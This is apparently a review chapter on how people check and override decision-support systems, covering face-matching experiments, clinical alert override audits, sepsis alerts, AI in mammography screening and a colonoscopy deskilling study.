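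This calculation assumes that the effects stay the same when errors become rarer, and they may not. Doctors who rarely see a mistake may check less, so each wrong answer would do more harm. Participants who saw several absurd suggestions in an hour-long experiment may also have become more suspicious than they would be at work. The formula also leaves out how serious each error is.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. An experimenter can write a plausible wrong diagnosis for a case where software would never make that mistake, or plant an error so crude that any doctor would notice. Studies that use a working system's own mistakes, such as the pathology experiment and the later mammography study, avoid this problem, but they still can't recreate a doctor's opportunities to correct an error. With a real patient, the doctor can order another test, ask a colleague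 or change the diagnosis when the treatment fails. The doctor also faces interruptions, other waiting patients and responsibility for any harm, which could make checking more or less thorough.

Studies closer to practice have found smaller effects, though they measured different things. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* used X-rays from a series of real pediatric patients. With AI, inexperienced doctors corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. They missed 100 fractures with AI and 129 without it.

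*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real consultations that looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and the comparison doesn't isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong.

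## Experiments with people checking a face-matching system

Someone who doubts a face-matching system's result often has to check it by eye, whereas a doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis can order another test. Most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces.

### How well people match faces unaided

People easily recognise a friend in two very different photographs, but find it much harder to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) put the average error rate on standard tests at 20% to 30% even with good images, compared with 50% for guessing.

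Matching faces for a living does not reliably make people better at it. Passport officers in one study averaged the same as untrained people, and individual officers scored from 57% to 95%, according to Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite similar results for notaries and supermarket cashiers. German passport officers beat novices, but those with longer service tended to score lower, so their initial training may have helped more than their experience. Professional facial examiners do reliably well, as do "super-recognisers", who have exceptional natural ability.

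People are also poor judges of their own face-matching skill. In an experiment in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), participants' confidence in their ability to match faces was not significantly related to their scores. Employers would therefore find good face matchers more reliably by testing applicants than by asking them how good they are.

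### When impostors are rare

In most face-matching tests, half of the pairs are mismatches, which show two different people. At a real checkpoint, probably fewer than 1% of travellers carry someone else's document, according to an estimate in *You shall not pass*. This matters because people may miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when 50% were.

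Psychologists distinguish between a person's *sensitivity* and their *criterion*. Sensitivity is the ability to tell matches from mismatches. The criterion is how alike two faces must look before the person answers "same", and it works like a system's match threshold. Someone who has just seen 30 matches in a row expects another, and so accepts a weaker likeness.

Such a shift can raise accuracy while making the check less useful. Suppose 900 of 1,000 travellers are honest, and an officer relaxes their criterion for accepting a match. The officer now turns away 90 honest travellers instead of 180, but misses 50 of the 100 impostors instead of 25. Total errors fall from 205 to 140.

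The evidence for the effect is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies in which the frequency of mismatches made no significant difference to performance, although participants in at least one of them shifted their criterion. In *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. No experiment cited here made mismatches as rare as they probably are at a border, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

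### The first experiments with labels

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann tested whether a computer's verdict would sway people who were supposed to check it. In each of three experiments, 30 students compared 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 were mismatches. Each pair carried a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%.

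In the first experiment, Fysh and Bindemann told the students to ignore the labels, but the labels still influenced them. Accuracy on matches was 81% with a correct label and 72% with a wrong one. On mismatches, it was 69% with a correct label and 61% with a wrong one.

In the second experiment, the students had to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The labels now had a larger effect:

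| Pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 85% correct | 74% correct | 66% correct |
| Different people | 70% correct | 69% correct | 48% correct |

The first row is relevant to the officer at the desk beside a passport gate. The students wrongly rejected 26% of the matches when the label was unresolved, as it would be after a chip failure, and 34% when the label was wrongly "different", so the machine's error made them more likely to reject a true match.

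The third experiment gave the students reason to trust the labels. No label was wrong in the first two thirds of the task, and during the first third the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. In the final third, some labels were wrong, and accuracy with those labels was 25 percentage points lower on matches and 39 points lower on mismatches than with correct labels. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label.

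The students also rejected many correct labels, but they were still more accurate than the labels overall. In the second experiment they judged about 79% of the labelled pairs correctly, whereas always following the label would have given 75%. This fits the override formula, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time leaves many errors to correct. But Fysh and Bindemann assigned the wrong labels without regard to difficulty, so many fell on pairs that people find easy. Real software tends to fail on pairs whose scores are close to its threshold, and Carragher and Hancock later found that people tend to find such pairs harder too.

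Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how a label changes a person's judgement. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of those who saw labels and "different" for the other half.

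Volunteers judged 25% of mismatched pairs to be the same person when the pairs were labelled "same", 17% when they were labelled "different", and 19% when there were no labels. The labels did not measurably change volunteers' sensitivity (how well they could tell matches from mismatches), but did change their criterion (how readily they answered "same"). This is evidence against Fysh and Bindemann's earlier suggestion that labels might draw attention away from the faces, which should have reduced sensitivity.

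Eighteen percent of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8% distrusted a computer's, but labels from either source swayed them equally. Gaube and colleagues later found much the same with doctors.

### People with the system and the system alone

Neither of these early studies measured how well the same people did without labels, and both used labels that were wrong far more often than a good system would be. Carragher and Hancock corrected both faults in five experiments with volunteers recruited online. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, and most groups saw a system's answer on the screen for the second set. The researchers based these answers on real software. It had made no mistakes on these pairs, so they reversed some of its answers, usually those with scores closest to the threshold.

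| System and instructions | System alone | People before advice | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told its accuracy | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Told its accuracy and shown its scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Told its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Told only that it was right on "most" pairs | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
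| Wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Told its accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Told only that it was right on "most" pairs | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every good system helped people, but people using a good system always did worse than the system alone. Neither telling them how accurate the system was nor showing them its similarity scores made a significant difference.

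Improving the system had little effect on the accuracy of the final decisions. People scored about 83% with the system that was 90.5% accurate and 83.5% or 86.6% with the one that was 97.6% accurate, even though the more accurate system made about a quarter as many errors. An agency that buys better software but leaves the final decision to a person with average face-matching ability may see little of the improvement.

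The row with easy errors is the most discouraging for human oversight, because the system's wrong answers made people less accurate even on pairs that around nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock chose these pairs and had expected participants to catch the mistakes and outperform the system.

The weak systems did no significant harm, even when people didn't know how weak the systems were. That suggests people can notice over time that a system is poor, at least when they can judge many of the pairs themselves.

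Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, found that people were worse at rejecting wrong advice when the faces were harder to match. They recruited 320 people online and gave some of them advice that was right only 5% of the time. After this advice, accuracy fell from 64% to 61% on ordinary pairs of faces and from 54% to 38% on hard pairs. Participants with hard pairs also rated accurate and inaccurate systems as about equally useful. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. A system that is almost always wrong is also unrealistic, though software can fail badly on a particular camera or in poor light.

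### Two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested whether people rely on a system more when they are in a hurry. They recruited 129 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged 78 pairs, half of them mismatches. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten.

After the faces disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and said how sure they were. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own, but could not look at the faces again. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and the researchers told participants this. It made two mistakes at each viewing time, one on a match and one on a mismatch.

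Accuracy averaged 65.3% before the advice and 78.9% after it. The table gives the results for each viewing time. The figures before advice are derived from the averages Hua and colleagues report. The last column shows how much accuracy fell on the pairs the system got wrong, as a share of its initial level.

| Viewing time | Before advice | After advice | Fall on the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
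| 2 seconds | about 62.8% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | about 65.5% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | about 67.6% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

People did worse in a hurry, but the advice made up for much of the difference. They gained about 15 points from it when they had two seconds and 12 when they had ten, a statistically significant difference.

Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of wrong answers they accepted. The percentages in the last column point towards an increase, but two errors per person at each viewing time are too few to confirm it or rule it out. Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier version with an easier test, where the results followed the expected pattern but were not significant. The evidence that hurried people gain more from good advice is so far stronger than the evidence that they accept more bad advice.

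### How many right answers people rejected

The override formula shows why participants fell so far short of the system's 92.3%. With *f* and *c* again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that people reject, the results give

0.789 = 0.923(1 − *f*) + 0.077*c*.

Participants must have ended up rejecting between about 14.5% and 22.9% of the system's correct answers (*f*). The lower figure applies if they caught none of the system's errors (*c* = 0), and the higher one if they caught all of them (*c* = 1).

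Even if participants had caught every error, *c*/*f* would have been about 4.4, far below the 12 needed to improve on a system this accurate.

Other figures from the experiment narrow the range. Participants switched to the system's answer 1,513 of the 9,288 times it was right and 138 of the 774 times it was wrong. Their accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell by an average of about 40%. If the 138 switches account for the whole fall, participants were right on about 44% of these pairs at first and about 26% after the advice. They would then have rejected about 17% of the system's right answers.

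In 1,000 pairs, the system alone would make 77 mistakes. On these estimates, participants would correct about 20 of them and add about 150 of their own.

The same figures suggest that participants had little idea when the system was wrong. They switched to the system's answer about half of the time when they had disagreed with a right answer, and about 40% of the time when they had disagreed with a wrong one. Their confidence in their own answer mattered much more than whether the system was right. Participants who called their first answer a guess changed it to match the system on 30% of pairs when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. For those who had been "definitely" sure, both figures were 6.7%.

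Relying on the system when unsure gives little protection here, although it is a sensible habit. The pairs of faces that confuse people are often hard for the software too, so people defer most readily when its answer is least reliable.

### A flawless system and few impostors

In the experiments by Hua and colleagues and by Carragher and Hancock, half of the pairs were mismatches and the researchers had planted the system's errors. Mueller and colleagues instead showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, only 16 of which were mismatches, along with the unaltered output of software that got every pair right. They told participants that the software had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

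Every override of this system was a mistake. Its advice improved people's accuracy, but none of the 110 participants in the two experiments that used it got every pair right.

Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" as advice shifted further towards answering "match" than those who also saw a similarity score, and so missed more mismatches. The shift was already visible in the first 40 pairs. Long runs of "match" from an accurate system may therefore add to the problem of rare mismatches, because both lead people to expect a match.

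### Trust in the system

If people lose accuracy by rejecting the system's correct answers, those who trust it more should do better. Carragher and colleagues tested this with 160 people and a system that was right on 95% of pairs. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% without the system's advice to 91.3% with it. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

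But trust also made people worse at catching errors. The system gave each participant wrong answers on two pairs. Those who trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who didn't. Without advice, both groups had judged about 1.6 of two comparable pairs correctly.

Someone who accepts every answer from this system scores 95%, more than the average participant, but contributes nothing as a check. Eight people did this. Another eight also scored 95%, but they corrected both of the system's errors and rejected two of its right answers. An employer looking only at accuracy could not tell which group had caught the system's errors.

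Fifteen people got every pair right. If all the participants had been equally able, luck would have produced only about three perfect scores, so some people are probably better at working with such a system. They were good at matching faces unaided, averaging 86.2%, but people who only equalled the system averaged nearly as much, 85.1%, so a test of unaided matching may not be enough to find them.

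Participants knew the system was right 95% of the time, but 79% of them predicted that they would score lower than that with its help. Carragher and colleagues could not tell why these participants did not accept more of its answers. Some may have thought that the task required them to use their own judgement.

Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between people's trust and how much they gained from the advice. Their questionnaire asked about attitudes to artificial intelligence in general, whereas Carragher and colleagues asked about the particular system and compared the answers with people's confidence in themselves. General attitudes to AI may be too remote from the decision to predict it.

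### From volunteers to officers

None of these experiments tested border officers checking a system's one-to-one matches. Carragher and Hancock describe the closest evidence, a study of a different task by White, Dunn and colleagues. Participants saw the eight faces that commercial software had ranked as most similar to a target, and had to pick out the right person or say that the person was not there. Students got more than half of the trials wrong, and so did passport staff who used such software every day. Picking from eight lookalikes is harder than judging one pair, so these error rates do not apply to a passport desk, but the result gives little reason to expect that daily use alone makes people good at checking the software.

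Professionals might still take more care than online volunteers, who had little to lose by being wrong. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues offered a 30% bonus for getting more than 80% of pairs right, but that is a much weaker incentive than the risk of letting in a criminal. Fear of such a mistake could make officers catch more impostors or turn away more honest travellers.

Officers also have more information than two photographs. They can ask a traveller to remove a hat or turn their head, inspect the passport and ask questions. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues could not look at the faces again after reading the advice, which must have made the advice harder to use well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiments could look for as long as they liked and still did worse than the system.

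How people respond to a good system's errors is much less certain than how they respond to its correct answers. Each participant with a good system saw between two and eight planted errors, except in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, where they saw none. Real errors at a border should be rarer than the planted ones.

The mix of cases differs too. Howard and colleagues suggest that because most refusals have an innocent cause, officers may get into the habit of explaining them away and overruling them. An officer monitoring the gates has the opposite problem, because the system has accepted almost everyone on the screen. Fysh and Bindemann report that one officer may have to watch up to seven gates at once, and in laboratory tests people match faces considerably worse when they deal with more than one person at a time.

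## What hospital records show about overrides

To audit overrides, researchers count them in a hospital's log and then have experts read the patients' records for a sample.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* shows how much work it takes to judge overrides from patient records. The study covered 36 primary-care practices linked to two Boston hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Six clinicians first set criteria and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases. For each sampled override, a reviewer checked whether the patient's kidney function had been steadily low for six months and whether the record supported the prescriber's stated reason. The reviewer also looked for signs that the prescriber had tried a substitute or started with a minimal dose. A physician reviewed each case again, and a third person helped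 settle disagreements.

The Boston reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In Seoul, kappa was 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the doctors' responses. A high kappa means reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be too strict or too lenient.

### Override rates, old and new

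The review by Poly and colleagues covers studies published up to early 2019. Clinicians in those studies overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. How many of the overrides were appropriate varied enormously, even for alerts of the same type:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
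| Older patients | 14.3–57% |

The actual range for kidney alerts is even wider, because the review's table includes a study that reported 12%. Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found more adverse drug events.

Override rates in more recent logs are close to 100%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in the same year. The older studies covered different hospitals, so these figures don't prove that override rates have risen.

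Masud and colleagues checked whether the patient had received the drug before, which a computer can do for every alert, instead of having experts review a sample. The patient had received it before in 70% of cases, and in 52% of cases had received it even after the allergy was recorded. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital may be able to safely suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts.

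That conclusion depends on patients having tolerated the earlier doses, but the study checked only whether they received them. If doctors override by habit, they may have given the earlier doses out of the same habit. Physicians at the hospital said informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same as the 98.9% for milder ones. Doctors who considered each alert carefully would override both groups at such similar rates only if nearly all the alerts in both were irrelevant.

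In Riyadh, doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years. Every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients set off 323 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides for Alsaidan and colleagues and judged 79% appropriate. But the sample contained about as many allergy alerts as duplicate-drug alerts, although duplicates made up 80% of all alerts and allergies less than 1%. Weighting each type by its actual frequency raises the share judged appropriate to about 86%.

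The most worrying result is that the pharmacists considered 14 of the 37 overrides of ordinary drug-allergy alerts they reviewed inappropriate. If that share held for all 11,122 such overrides, doctors wrongly dismissed about 4,200 allergy warnings, or one in every thousand overrides of all kinds. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would miss them.

### Two audits with opposite results

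The audits in Boston and Seoul seem to contradict each other. Reviewers in Seoul considered almost all the overrides justified, while those in Boston considered only 85 of the 289 they sampled (29.4%) justified.

| Out of 100 alerts | Seoul emergency department | Boston kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 93 | 78 |
| Overridden appropriately | 89 | 23 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 4 | 55 |

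On these figures, at least 55 of every 100 Boston alerts were right, compared with seven in Seoul, so ignoring an alert was much more likely to be a mistake in Boston.

The choice of alerts explains part of this. The Boston practices had already switched off warnings about mild kidney problems to spare doctors unimportant alerts, while Park and colleagues picked 20 alerts that doctors in Seoul often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant. The treatments also differed. A dose above the usual limit may be reasonable for one night in an emergency department, but an outpatient may take an unsuitable diabetes drug for years.

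The reviewers also used different standards. Those in Seoul asked whether the alert suited the patient's condition, while those in Boston wanted evidence in the record for the override. Boston prescribers most often said that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers accepted this reason in only 58 of 180 cases. In some of the other 122, the prescriber may have known something about the patient that was not in the record. But such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because reviewers accepted only about 5% of overrides for new prescriptions, where the patient had less history with the drug.

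The Boston sample was also limited to the 40 prescribers who had each received more than 20 kidney alerts, out of 584 who had received any. Sampling frequent overriders heavily made little difference, since 28.4% of their overrides were appropriate, compared with 31.6% for the others in the sample. But nobody reviewed the overrides of the remaining 544 prescribers, who overrode less often, about 70% of the time, and may have been better at choosing which alerts to override.

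### What a click means

Logs count every override as a rejection of the advice, but the clinician may only be putting off a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Measuring again before changing a drug is sensible, but the log records only the doctor's intention, not whether the doctor followed through.

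Sometimes the alert reaches the wrong person or comes at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert appears if a physician opens the list before the pharmacists have finished. The physician is right to dismiss it, even though someone still needs to verify the list.

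Comparing departments by their override rates can be equally misleading. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings, while those in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. Across all departments, clinicians overrode 60% of warnings for patients who had taken these drugs before and only about 4% for those who hadn't. Family doctors probably see more patients who already use the drugs, so their higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they are less careful.

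Accepted alerts are no easier to interpret than overridden ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital where the software stopped 1% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 97% of those that triggered a mandatory alert. The levels covered different problems, but doctors also had little choice about mandatory alerts, so the 97% is weak evidence that they agreed with them. In Seoul, doctors could ignore any alert, yet the alerts logged as accepted were about as likely to be relevant as those logged as overridden (14 of 182 against 14 of 200).

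The log may not match the patient's chart. Researchers manually checked 65 of the overrides from the data set of 850,672 alerts and found that the log and the chart agreed in 88% of cases. They disagreed in the rest because some alerts were missing from the chart.

### Sepsis alerts

Drug alerts appear when a doctor enters an order, so the doctor is always there to answer them. A sepsis alert can appear at any hour and may go unopened, so its log has to distinguish clinicians who considered and dismissed the alert from those who never responded.

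Recent evaluations show why clinicians might stop responding to alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Of the hospital stays in which the model flagged the patient as high-risk, 14.5% involved sepsis. But the model recalculates the risk repeatedly, so a patient who never develops sepsis can cross the threshold many times. When the researchers evaluated each prediction separately, only about 4% of alerts were true, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. This lower rate is closer to what clinicians on a ward experience.

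One remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, this would have cut alerts substantially, but most of the remaining ones would still have been false. Sepsis is rare enough among inpatients that even a fairly good model can produce mostly false alerts.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It is an opinion article citing someone else's data, and it doesn't explain what counted as acknowledging an alert. A nurse who went straight to the patient without clicking on the alert might have been counted as ignoring it.

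Clinicians responded very differently to TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a 2022 study at five hospitals, Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They therefore dismissed most of the alerts they evaluated. Mirugwe credits clinicians' involvement in the design for much of the difference between the two systems, but notes that the systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

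A companion study by Adams, Henry and colleagues linked these responses to survival. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics, deaths in hospital were about 19% less common, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* takes such results to suggest that the benefit may depend heavily on a timely response. But patients were not randomly assigned to quick confirmation. Clinicians may have been slow to confirm alerts for patients with confusing symptoms, who could have been more likely to die anyway, and adjustment can't fully correct for that.

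### When software challenges a radiologist

Breast screening produces better records of disagreement, because the radiologist often gives a verdict before seeing the software's result. The largest set comes from PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of using software with a "safety net". If a radiologist read a mammogram as normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

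This is how the disputes went among the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Software found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had read it as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| Screening unit recalled the woman for tests | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

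Radiologists accepted the software's assessment in 48% of the cases where they disagreed with it. When they did, 19% of the women turned out to have cancer, a high yield for a second look at about one mammogram in 120. Radiologists also seem to have taken the alerts seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on the flagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those the software had not classified.

The radiologist overrode the alert in the other 1,156 disputes. It won't be clear whether those overrides were right until follow-up shows which of the women developed cancer. Some accepted alerts may not have benefited the patient either, because 61 of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have caused harm.

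The software also tagged 59% of mammograms in this group as normal. Radiologists disputed the tag in 8,032 of these cases and sent them to a panel, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Disputing a "normal" tag led to about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three when radiologists deferred to the safety net.

These figures may reflect automation bias, with some radiologists looking less carefully when they saw a normal tag. In the comparison group, where the software ran but its tags were hidden, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when the tags were visible. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and some switched to another program for difficult cases, so the two groups were not equivalent. The numbers of cancers are also small.

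After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists using the software detected about one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no increase in recalls. The safety net therefore probably helped radiologists find far more cancers than they may have missed because of the "normal" tag.

### Panels and findings flagged only by AI

In other programmes, a panel decides what to do when the software flags a mammogram that the radiologists considered normal. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, panels recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the software, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Among the women recalled, however, cancer was much more common if the flag came from the software. AuntMinnieEurope gives the same figures and adds that the cancer comparison used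 radiologist flags raised by a single radiologist alone.

Two studies make it possible to see whether other panels behave the same way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in Aberdeen, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German screening unit. The German figures in the table come from subtracting the results of two human readers from the results with the software added.

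| Source of the flag | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, one radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Sweden, software only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Aberdeen, software only | 55 of 1,345 (4.1%) | 11 of 55 (20%) | 0.8 |
| Germany, software only | 149 of 861 (17%) | 10 of 149 (7%) | 1.2 |

The Swedish panels seem to have demanded more evidence before acting on the software's flags, although these flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. That yield alone doesn't show that the panels should have recalled more of the women. If the software flagged a few obvious cancers and many obviously harmless marks, a good panel would recall few women and find cancer in many of them. The German panel recalled about four times as large a share but found only slightly more cancers per flag, which suggests that extra recalls may find few additional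 cancers. But the programmes used different software and thresholds, so this comparison is rough.

In Aberdeen, the panel usually had a specific reason to reject a flag. In 54% of rejected cases the area looked the same as on an earlier mammogram, and in 30% it had benign features. The panel spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged cases, and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. This could mean that the cases were easy or that the reviews were cursory, and three years of follow-up will help to show which. The panel sometimes reversed its own decisions after seeing the software's result, and four of the 11 extra cancers were in women it had previously decided at arbitration not to recall.

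Only follow-up can show how many rejected flags were correct. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) did not have to wait for it, because they used old mammograms from two London screening centres and later records showed which women had developed cancer. Software replaced the second radiologist, and pairs drawn from 22 readers settled the cases that needed arbitration.

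The software advised recalling 3,124 women without cancer, and the pairs correctly rejected that advice for 2,307 of them. They also rejected it for 93 women who had cancer or developed it later, so there were about 25 correct overrides for each mistaken one. The overrides may still have done more harm than good, because a delayed cancer diagnosis could easily be more than 25 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall.

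Not all 93 were clear mistakes. Doctors had originally found only 13 of these cancers at the screening in question. Another 28 appeared before the next screening, and doctors found the other 52 at that screening, so some may have been barely visible earlier. The software had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a recorded location. A panel that looked there and saw nothing would have had good reason to reject the flag.

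Earlier images may explain some of the remaining errors. They were available for 75% of the women whose cancers the pairs dismissed, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the software. A slow-growing cancer can look unchanged from earlier images, and lack of change was also the Aberdeen panel's most common reason for rejecting a flag. The software in London did not analyse earlier images, so readers may have thought their own judgement was better than the software's, and it usually was.

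This was a reading exercise that affected no patients, and the readers may have been more willing to reject a flag than they would be in a clinic. The exercise also can't rule out that the panel, rather than the software, is the limiting factor in live programmes. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software together flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Arbitration reduced that share to 9%, little better than the 6% for two human readers.

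### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Software that checks a whole consultation can flag many more possible problems than software that looks for one disease. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested such a tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. The tool, AI Consult, used a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to look at red warnings before continuing, but they could keep their decision.

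The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

In the log, about 35–40% of early visits with a red warning ended with the warning unresolved. The share fell to about 20% after Penda coached its staff and encouraged them to use the tool, so clinicians' willingness to act on a warning evidently depended on more than the software. But a resolved warning may mean only that the clinician added a missing detail to the notes. The reviewing physicians worked from the same notes, so better record-keeping could have made the care look better than it was. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups.

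### Whether unaided skill declines

An override is only as good as the clinician's judgement, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills implies that regular use of software could weaken that judgement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on live colonoscopy video. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

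The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex.

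Critics pointed out that something else might have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In the later period, doctors using the software also found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Such software usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or working conditions may have been worse.

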